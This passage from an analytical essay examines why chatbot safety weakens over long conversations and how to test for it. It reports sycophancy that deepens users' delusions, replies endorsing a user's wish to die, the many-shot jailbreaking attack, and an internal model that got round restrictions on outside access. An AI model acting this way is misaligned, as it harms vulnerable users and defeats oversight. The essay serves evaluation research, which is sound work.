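where *D* is the gap at one turn and Δ*D* is its change by the next. A negative *b* means that large gaps tend to shrink, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back. But a noisy measurement can produce a negative *b* without any such force, since an unusually high reading tends to come before a lower one. GPT-4.1 also read the same growing conversation, so any drift that it shared with the other models would not appear in the gap. And the runs were short, only eight turns in one of the two tasks.

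All of this evidence is about following instructions. It applies to safety rules in a system prompt, such as Anthropic's instruction to watch for a growing detachment from reality, but less clearly to behavior learned in training. Forgotten instructions can't explain the failures in Anthropic's December 2025 tests, which used no system prompt. Some companion chatbots could even give safer replies when they stop following the system prompt, if the underlying model is more cautious than the character it was assigned.

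Filling the context with harmless text would be a good test of this mechanism, because the system prompt would shrink to 1% of the context, just as it does in a troubled conversation. If the model still followed its instructions, the system prompt's small share of the context could not be the reason they weaken in troubled conversations.

### Continuing the pattern of earlier replies

Before a language model becomes a chatbot, it learns to predict how texts continue, and most texts are consistent. A character who flatters the hero on one page will probably flatter him on the next. In a chat, the text the model continues includes its own earlier replies, so each unsafe reply makes another one a more natural continuation.

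The harmed users' logs fit this account, since a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion was more likely to do so again. However, the endorsements could also have recurred because the messages were about the same topic. Experimental evidence comes from many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that Anil and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model becomes more likely to comply with the next harmful request. Examples in the context can therefore overcome safety training, but these experiments don't measure how much a single concession matters in a conversation with a distressed user.

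Earlier replies don't fully determine how a model responds later. In the test with the invented user Lee, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer even after reading unsafe replies presented as their own. They apparently treated the history as a problem to correct.

A model's safety behavior can also recover during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen consistently answered requests for unethical information. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that harmless replies can also set a pattern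 for the model to follow.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot's earlier unsafe replies lead to later ones by keeping every user message in a long conversation and replacing only the unsafe replies with safe ones. If the next reply were just as unsafe as before, the earlier replies would not be the cause.

### Drift away from the assistant character

A newly trained language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In this view, the safe behavior belongs to that character, so the model may stop behaving safely if a conversation draws it into another role.

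Lu and colleagues looked for this inside three open-weight models: Qwen 3 32B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal behavior. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

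They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models had no system prompt, so any drift could not come from forgetting one. In conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant character. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Four kinds of user message tended to come before replies far from the assistant end:

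- emotional disclosures from a vulnerable user
- pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings
- demands that it describe what its experience feels like
- requests to write in a particular author's voice

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models in their usual role. The coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit as the therapy-like ones but produced only slight drift, so length alone had little effect over that range.

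The user's latest message predicted most of a reply's position on the axis (R² of 0.53–0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction). This suggests that the model is responding to messages that would move it at any point in a conversation, rather than drifting a little further each turn. Much of the drift could therefore come from changes in what the user writes, although those messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation. Sending the late messages at the start of new conversations would test this. If the model moved just as far, that would indicate that the long history had no direct effect on it.

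Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the model's position affects its safety. They set a floor on it with a method called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis, τ is the floor, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position on the axis. If *v* has length 1 and the floor is 5, the formula adds 3 to a position of 2 to bring it up to 5, and leaves any position above 5 unchanged. When the researchers applied this at several layers at once in Qwen and Llama, harmful replies to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

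They also replayed troubled conversations with the same user messages and the floor in place. In one, Llama originally endorsed a simulated user's veiled wish to die, but with the floor it treated the messages as signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen originally told a user with delusions about AI consciousness, "You're not losing touch with reality," but gave a more measured answer with the floor. Since the user's messages were identical, the difference must come from the change inside the model.

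Leaving the assistant character isn't always dangerous. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the models gave more harmful replies as the demon. The replayed conversations are only a few examples, and none of the three models is among the most capable. It has not yet been shown whether today's commercial chatbots drift in the same way.

### Sycophancy and the user's belief

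The mechanisms so far change the chatbot, but a conversation can also go wrong when the chatbot follows the same rule throughout and only the user changes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model.

A user wonders whether a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, is true. In their simulations the claim is true, but the user starts out with 50% confidence in it. Each round has four steps:

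1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% sure the claim is false, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
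4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report against the claim multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure the claim is false, the user needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, because 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5^12 is about 130.

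The feedback comes from the first and third steps. If *b* is the user's current confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports it is

π*b* + 0.4(1 − π)

With π = 0.6, that chance is 46% at the start. It rises to 70% once the user is 90% sure of the falsehood, or falls to 22% if she becomes 90% sure of the truth instead. The tipping point is about 57% confidence in the falsehood, above which the reports on average make her more confident in it. A few misleading reports early on can be enough to bring her to that level.

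Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy and counted those in which the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. They cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic at a rate of 50–70% in 2025. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer simulated users than a sycophantic one.

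They then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that never lies but still chooses which true facts to report. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, since a chatbot can mislead by leaving things out. The other was a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. Spirals became much rarer, but they stayed above the baseline when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates they became less common because the user soon caught on. Sycophancy still had an effect with both remedies together, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than made-up ones. Allan Brooks also suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him but continued to spiral.

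In the basic version of the model, the "ideal Bayesian" of the title reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. She also has nobody else to ask. Chandra and colleagues say their model gives an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but a real user can talk to a relative, see a doctor or open another chatbot, as Brooks did with Gemini. Someone who reasons less well but has such sources could do better than the simulated user. The limit is more relevant to people who have withdrawn from everyone else.

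In this model the rate of sycophancy never changes, so the chatbot's safety behavior doesn't decline. The log of a spiral would still look like decline, because more of the later replies support the false belief. The mechanism could therefore explain harm after weeks of use even if the chatbot responds to each message exactly as it did on the first day. So far the causal evidence comes only from a simulation. If people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot for weeks became no more confident in false ideas than people who talked to an impartial one, the mechanism would matter little in practice.

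### Accumulated text and stated beliefs

A chatbot's stated views can also change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the same questions again. In some tests the model also had to choose an action, to show whether its behavior changed too.

After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with factual information, its position shifted in 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted far less, in 24.9% of cases with debate and 27.2% with factual persuasion. The models' stated views changed in the first few rounds, while changes in the actions they chose kept growing as the conversation went on. A short test might therefore detect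 the change in stated views but underestimate the change in actions.

These shifts aren't all losses of safety. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and they counted a change in either direction as a shift. They report that Claude often refused and tended to persuade its partner that a request might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's shifts may have been improvements.

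Reading had a smaller effect, but it occurred without anyone trying to persuade the models. Grok 4's stated positions on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts with a political slant. The figures were lower when models did their own online research, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4, perhaps because research tools keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive texts it came early or not at all.

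To find out what caused the change, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. After reading the shortened conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 83–90% of cases, compared with 90% for the full texts. (These rates are higher than the 27.2% because this test used a small selection of texts and questions.) The general slant of a text therefore seems to matter more than specific facts in it. A user's worldview might likewise influence a chatbot's replies on subjects the two have never discussed. That is an extrapolation, since nobody in the study was delusional or in distress.

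The experiment shows that added text changes a model's answers, but Geng and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. It could be any of the mechanisms above, such as drift in character or continuation of a pattern. A useful comparison would be to have the model read 80,000 tokens of neutral material. If its answers changed just as often, the slant of the text could not be the explanation.

### Classifiers that judge one message at a time

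The last cause is in the product around the model. A classifier that scores each message separately can miss a danger that is clear only from the whole conversation, as with Sewell Setzer's final messages.

A classifier might start with a 1% estimate that a user is in crisis. Over several weeks, the user sends 12 slightly worrying messages about sleeping badly, giving things away or avoiding friends. If each message is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone in crisis as from someone who isn't, each one judged separately raises the estimate from 1% to only about 1.5%, which is below any sensible threshold for flagging. Together, the 12 messages raise it to about 57% if they count as independent evidence.

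A classifier that reads single messages can miss a crisis that shows only as a pattern across many. Because a pattern takes time to form, this failure appears mainly in long use and can look like decline from outside, though it isn't. Reading the whole conversation should help in principle, but Rivasseau argues, without an experiment, that classifiers for long contexts face the same shortage of training data as the models do. If a classifier that read whole conversations caught no more crises than one that read single messages, failure to see the pattern would not be the main problem.

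### Which mechanisms have causal evidence?

Drift away from the assistant character has the strongest support. Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal position, kept the user's messages the same, and got safer replies. They haven't shown that a conversation's length causes this drift, since its subject seems to matter more. There is also causal evidence that a model's attention to its system prompt affects how well it follows instructions, but it comes from an old model and tasks such as replying in French. Many-shot jailbreaking shows that examples in the context can weaken refusals under attack. Geng and colleagues show that accumulated text changes a model's answers, but not how.

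Only simulations provide causal evidence that a chatbot's sycophancy and a user's beliefs reinforce each other, although the chat logs are consistent with this. Training on short dialogues may well explain the decline in long conversations, but no published experiment has tested that explanation on safety behavior. Classifiers that check one message at a time can't detect a pattern across messages, but no one knows how many of the known harms a better classifier would have prevented.

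The live conversations in these experiments were short, generally no more than 15 exchanges. The results can explain how a chatbot's safety behavior might weaken within an evening, and the steep early fall that Salmani and Lewis measured fits that timescale. If safety behavior also weakens between turn 50 and turn 500, the more likely causes are training on short dialogues and the system prompt's shrinking share of the context, because both would make the problem worse with every added turn, whatever the conversation is about.

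## Why do short-prompt tests miss these failures?

Developers run most routine safety tests on single messages or short dialogues. A test that ends after one reply can't detect that a chatbot becomes less safe by turn 200, so the chatbot may still get a nearly perfect score.

### The standard test

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and other content that its policy forbids. A standard test of this kind has four steps:

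1. The developer writes a fixed list of prompts meant to draw forbidden content out of the model.
2. The model answers each prompt once, in a new conversation.
3. A classifier, a model judge or a human reviewer labels each reply as safe or unsafe.
4. The developer averages the labels into a score for each category.

By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfect on its standard set of safety tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to replace it with "Production Benchmarks," which resemble real use and contain conversations of several turns. The company deliberately made the new set harder, so the lower scores on it don't measure the effect of the extra turns.

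A model with a perfect test score can still fail. If it gives no unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, there would be a 45% chance of at least one failure over 200 replies. The 0.3% limit applies only to messages like the test prompts.

### What each step hides

Prompts on a fixed list have to make sense without any history, so they tend to be explicit. Such a list would be unlikely to include Sewell Setzer's last messages about coming home. Explicit prompts can still expose weaknesses. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide. Associated Press (2025) reported that the chatbots generally avoided answering the riskiest questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm.

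A test that stops after one reply can't show how the chatbot behaves when the user writes back. ChatGPT would have passed such a test in Adam Raine's alleged exchange of 21 March 2025, because it gave in only after his second message.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that many harms develop through this back-and-forth and that current tests are wrongly designed for a single "universal" user. A flattering reply that most people would shrug off may encourage someone in a manic episode. Part of the harm is also a change in the user, such as new beliefs or growing dependency, which nobody can measure by labeling the chatbot's replies.

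Tests with more turns can still fail to show when in a dialogue the failures happen. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, has 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. A model judge labels a whole dialogue unsafe if the chatbot shows the harmful behavior anywhere in it. If the failure rate stayed at 5% per reply, the share of unsafe dialogues would rise from 5% at one turn to 30% at seven, even with no decline in the chatbot's safety. The judge also records which replies were unsafe, so researchers could calculate the failure rate at each turn.

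Tests of multi-turn attacks generally stop once the chatbot fails, as SIM-VAIL did. Salmani and Lewis note that automated attacks mostly succeed in fewer than five turns, so even these tests rarely cover long conversations.

An average failure rate can hide failures in rare long conversations. Suppose 99 out of 100 conversations have 5 turns and a failure rate of 0.5% per reply, while one has 200 turns and a failure rate of 5%. If each conversation counts equally, the average failure rate is 0.55%, barely higher than in the short conversations. But the long conversation would contain about 80% of the expected failures.

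Tests can also give very different results for the same model. When Anthropic had one model play out troubling scenarios with Claude over dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5 and two other recent models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course in only 10% of them. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Still, good results in conversations a model handles from the start don't show that it can correct course in one that has already gone wrong.

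### The cost of long tests

Long tests cost far more than their length suggests, because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If each turn adds *a* tokens, the model reads *a* tokens at the first turn, 2*a* at the second and so on. Over *n* turns, the total is

*a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If each turn adds 400 tokens and the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, it processes 6,000 tokens over 5 turns and about 8 million over 200. The longer conversation has 40 times as many turns but requires 1,340 times as much processing. With the same 8 million tokens, a team could run about 20,000 one-turn tests.

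Caching reduces this cost by storing the model's work on earlier text, so the model has to process only the new text at each turn. If using the stored text were free, 200 turns would cost as much as 80,000 tokens at the normal price, which is 40 times the cost of 5 turns. If stored text were charged at a tenth of the normal price, 200 turns would cost as much as 876,000 tokens, which is 365 times the cost of 5 turns.

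Long conversations are also harder to test for other reasons. A simulated user and a model judge that scores each reply in context must process the conversation too. The replies have to be generated one after another, so at ten seconds per turn, a 5-turn test takes less than a minute and a 200-turn test takes 33 minutes, although a team can run many conversations at once. Because replies within a conversation influence each other, 200 replies from one conversation give a less certain estimate of the failure rate than 200 replies from separate ones.

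These costs matter most when a team is comparing many versions of a model. OpenAI built its GPT-4 tests partly to speed up such comparisons during training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it often tests many small training changes separately before combining them in one update. Suppose a team tests 20 versions a day on 1,000 cases each. The models would read 8 million tokens a day in one-turn tests and 161 billion in 200-turn tests. If cached text costs a tenth as much, the 200-turn tests would cost the same as reading 17.5 billion uncached tokens. The team would have good reason to use short tests every day and save long ones for a few candidates, if it ran them at all.

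### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Launch tests can also miss faults unrelated to conversation length. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had checked the update with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test messages, and with safety tests. The safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users but included some questions on subjects such as suicide. Expert testers also talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which OpenAI compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

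Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call."

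OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

A short test could probably have caught this fault if its prompts had been designed to invite flattery, but a fixed list of prompts is unlikely to reveal a problem that none of them was written to find. The user trial had a different weakness, because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in such a trial.

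In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might like each flattering reply but still be worse off after a month of them.

The Raines allege, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts." OpenAI describes a wider range of checks, at least by spring 2025. But the warning that April came from people who had talked with the model, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other results.

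GPT-5 showed a similar gap. In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI said it was still developing ways to measure how the model responded to emotional dependency and mental distress. In October, OpenAI published results from new tests of both, on which the August version scored 0.273 out of 1 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.926 and 0.976 for an updated version. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on these tests don't represent average use, so the 0.273 score doesn't mean that 73% of ordinary replies about mental health were unsafe. The August version had been in public use for weeks before OpenAI published any score that revealed the problem.

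OpenAI has since added longer tests. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the length of use mattered more directly. An internal model that could work by itself for very long periods spent an hour on one task finding a way around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing launch tests had not captured such behavior. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training the model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. These findings concern autonomous work rather than conversations with distressed users, but OpenAI's recommendation that tests match the length of real use applies to both.

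### The app and the programming interface

A longer test can still mislead if it isn't run on the product people use. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send messages to a model. Most people use an app or website, where the developer may add a system prompt, filters and other layers.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website and through the API. The study used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and interface. The opening messages included conspiracy theories and signs of mania. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

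Two assistants scored each reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several. The table gives the average total per reply.

| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, website | Protective, API | Protective, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
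| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but there were so few conversations that these differences could be due to chance. An API test can therefore make a product look either more or less dangerous than it is.

OpenAI presents the API versions that Kirgis and colleagues tested as the models used in ChatGPT, so the gap may come from the surrounding system. For example, ChatGPT may have passed some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, as OpenAI had announced it might. A research assistant noted that one GPT-4o conversation on the website "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o." The note is consistent with such a switch but doesn't confirm it.

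On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally likely to reinforce delusions and escalate the conversation in the first few turns but differed sharply in the second half, so a five-turn test could have missed most of the difference. GPT-4o did better on the website than through the API at first, but that advantage disappeared after about turn 15.

Averages over all 20 turns hid another difference. On the website, the two models had almost the same average score for referring users to help, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-5. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. One assistant wrote of a GPT-4o conversation that "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched and started to escalate rapidly." The graders agreed fairly well on whether a reply referred the user to help (kappa .730), but not on whether it was sycophantic (kappa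 .195). The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so conversation length alone may not explain the changes.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior through the API. In October, through the same endpoint, it showed more protective than harmful behavior. GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, which suggests that the change was in GPT-5 rather than in the test.

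Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they didn't test the effect of memory. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude in the app and on the website, with free and paid accounts, and with memory on and off. It found that Claude pointed testers to crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

### What short tests are good for

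Short tests let a developer send the same messages to two versions of a model. In a live conversation, the simulated user reacts to each version differently, so the two conversations soon diverge. Short tests are therefore good at catching regressions, where behavior has become worse since the last version. For example, OpenAI found that the faster version of GPT-5 did worse on tests of whether a user's message could override the system's instructions, and it promised a fix.

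Short-prompt tests also make it practical to measure rare errors. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, or about 1 in 1,300. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of prompts, and running thousands of 200-turn conversations would be very expensive. Developers need to measure these refusals because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unsafe replies.

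Fixed tests can correctly predict a large improvement in real use. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score of GPT-5's faster version was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two measures aren't identical, though, and the random sample of real replies could miss worse behavior in rare long conversations.

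Short tests are less reliable for choosing between models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared models' scores on single requests with their scores in conversations of several turns. The rankings were similar overall (a correlation of 0.732; 1 would mean identical rankings), but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

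Failing a short test is useful evidence, because a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer to a first message already has a problem. Passing one reveals much less about how the chatbot will behave at turn 200. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Salmani and Lewis recommend that any benchmark used to show compliance specify which real-world conditions it represents. The standard test represents the first reply in a new conversation.

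## How can the effect of conversation length be measured?

In the main experiments on long conversations, other things change along with length. Researchers can isolate the effect of length by building the conversation histories themselves and changing one thing at a time.

### What counts as a failure

A study needs a definition of failure that two people would apply in the same way. If a user announces that he will stop taking his psychiatric medication, for example, a reply might fail if it supports the plan or doesn't suggest talking to his doctor. Researchers can then calculate three outcomes:

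- The per-reply failure rate at each length shows whether safety behavior declines.
- The time to first failure is the number of turns before the first unsafe reply.
- The recovery rate is the share of unsafe replies that a safe reply follows.

Different measures can give different impressions of the same conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. But of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (about 20%) had a safe third reply. A score that counts every conversation with an unsafe reply doesn't distinguish those 495 from conversations that stayed unsafe.

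Researchers can also separate conversations that fail at the first reply from those that start safely and fail later. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) did this for mental health support in Chinese and found that, for most models, most of the conversations that failed had started safely. This split shows how much a one-turn test misses, but it doesn't show decline, because a constant failure rate at each reply can produce the same pattern.

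### Causes that grow together

At least five things tend to increase during a troubled conversation, and any of them could make the next reply less safe:

- the number of turns
- the number of tokens, which isn't the same thing, since 20 long turns can contain more text than 200 short ones
- the share of the conversation about a dangerous subject
- the user's persistence, such as repeating a request after a refusal
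- the chatbot's earlier concessions, meaning unsafe replies that are still in the context

If every long conversation in a sample also contains concessions by the chatbot, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of the concessions. Researchers have to create the missing combinations, such as a long conversation in which the chatbot made no concessions. A factorial design does this by testing every combination of the causes it includes.

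### A replay test with four kinds of history

Suppose the final message is the one about stopping medication. It makes sense without any history, so it can also open a new chat. A factorial replay test could then go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred such final messages from many different users, or write them with clinicians.
2. Pair each message with four kinds of history: none, neutral filler (recipes, travel plans, help with a spreadsheet), an on-topic history in which every reply is safe, and the same on-topic history with one concession.
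3. Prepare each history except the empty one at 10, 50 and 200 turns. At 400 tokens per turn, that is 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens.
4. Send each history and its final message to the model with the same system prompt and settings, and score only the next reply.

The value of these ten conditions depends on how carefully the researchers build the histories. If the 200-turn history is also more disturbing than the 10-turn one, the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of severity. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the last ten turns identical at every length and adding earlier turns of similar severity before them.

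The concession should be a single changed reply, for example one in which the chatbot agrees that the user's doctors have misunderstood him. It should come a fixed number of turns before the final message, such as five, so that it isn't further back in longer conversations.

The tested model should write the safe replies itself. Moore and colleagues caution that another model's replies can put the tested model in a position it would never have reached on its own. Even then, that problem remains for the concession if the conversation history shows the tested model giving advice that it would almost never give.

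The table shows invented failure rates for such a test. With no history, the rate is 20%.

| History | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| On-topic, all replies safe | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| On-topic, one concession | 24% | 30% | 41% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- **Long filler against short filler** isolates length when the history contains nothing dangerous. Here it adds 5 percentage points.
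- **Safe on-topic history against filler of the same length** isolates the subject. Signs of illness make this model more careful by 4 points at 10 turns but by only 1 point at 200.
- **Concession against no concession, at the same length,** isolates one earlier unsafe reply. It adds 8 points at 10 turns and 17 at 200.
- **The growth of that gap from 8 to 17 points** shows whether a long history makes a concession more harmful.

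In this example, length explains only part of the rise from 20% in a new chat to 41% with the longest troubled history. Long filler adds 5 points, the subject subtracts 1 and the concession adds 17. Length still matters to the concession's effect, because 9 of those 17 points appear only when the history is long. A study that compared only the new chat with the longest troubled history might attribute all 21 points to length.

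Filler can make the test message an abrupt change of subject, as when a user who has been discussing recipes announces that he is stopping his medication, and that abruptness may affect the reply. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied when models under adversarial pressure become inconsistent, found that abrupt shifts in a conversation raised the risk of failure, while gradual changes of topic were associated with resilience. Comparing long filler with short filler avoids this problem because both end in the same abrupt shift, but comparing filler with an empty history does not.

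Researchers could also separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of the amount of text by comparing 200 turns of 100 tokens with 50 turns of 400 tokens, since both total 20,000 tokens. They could measure the effect of the user's persistence by comparing a history in which the user raises the plan once with one in which he raises it ten times and the chatbot objects each time.

The replay test can show how a concession affects the next reply, but measuring how often the chatbot would make one requires live conversations.

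### How many replies a study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the failure rate from 30% to 41%, about the size that Moore and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. If the replies are independent, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.41, *n* is about 290 replies per condition. Detecting a rise half as large would take about 1,140. The most dangerous failures are often rare, and detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation.

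Replies in histories from the same user tend to resemble each other. The design effect measures how much larger the sample has to be as a result:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of replies per user and *r* is the correlation between replies from the same user, where 0 means they are no more alike than replies from different users and 1 means they are identical. With 16 replies per user and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, and the required sample rises from 290 to about 730 replies per condition, or 46 users. If *r* is 0.3, the required sample rises to about 1,600 replies.

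Collecting more replies per user can't make up for having too few users, because *K* users provide at most as much information as *K*/*r* independent replies. With *r* = 0.1, the 18 users in Moore and colleagues' test could never provide more information than 180 independent replies.

That limit applies to comparisons between separate groups of replies. The factorial test can do better because it sends the same final message in every condition, so researchers can compare each reply with its counterpart. Suppose 17% of messages get a safe reply with the short history and an unsafe one with the long history, while 6% do the opposite. The failure rate still rises by 11 points, but detecting it takes only about 140 independent pairs. The analysis still needs to correct for repeated users, because length may affect replies to some users more than others.

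Researchers must subtract one difference from another to test whether the concession's effect grows with length, which roughly doubles the number of replies needed in each condition. Nine comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 37% chance of producing at least one if they were independent. Researchers should therefore name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

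Once the replies are in, the error bars have to reflect the grouping too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of replies, *s*ᵢ is the score of one reply and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different replies from the same user. If one user's replies are mostly worse than average and another's mostly better, the products are positive and the error bars widen.

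This method needs many users. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, standard errors of this kind tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model for small grouped samples. Moore and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws users and then each user's conversations. For their main comparisons between models, they also repeated the analysis 18 times, leaving out a different user each time. No comparison changed direction, which suggests that no single user was responsible for the results.

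### Time to first failure

In live conversations, researchers can also measure how long a chatbot stays safe. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental health dialogues, argues that failure rates aren't enough without the time to the first failure. But many conversations end before the chatbot fails. Statisticians call these cases censored, because researchers don't know when the failure would have happened.

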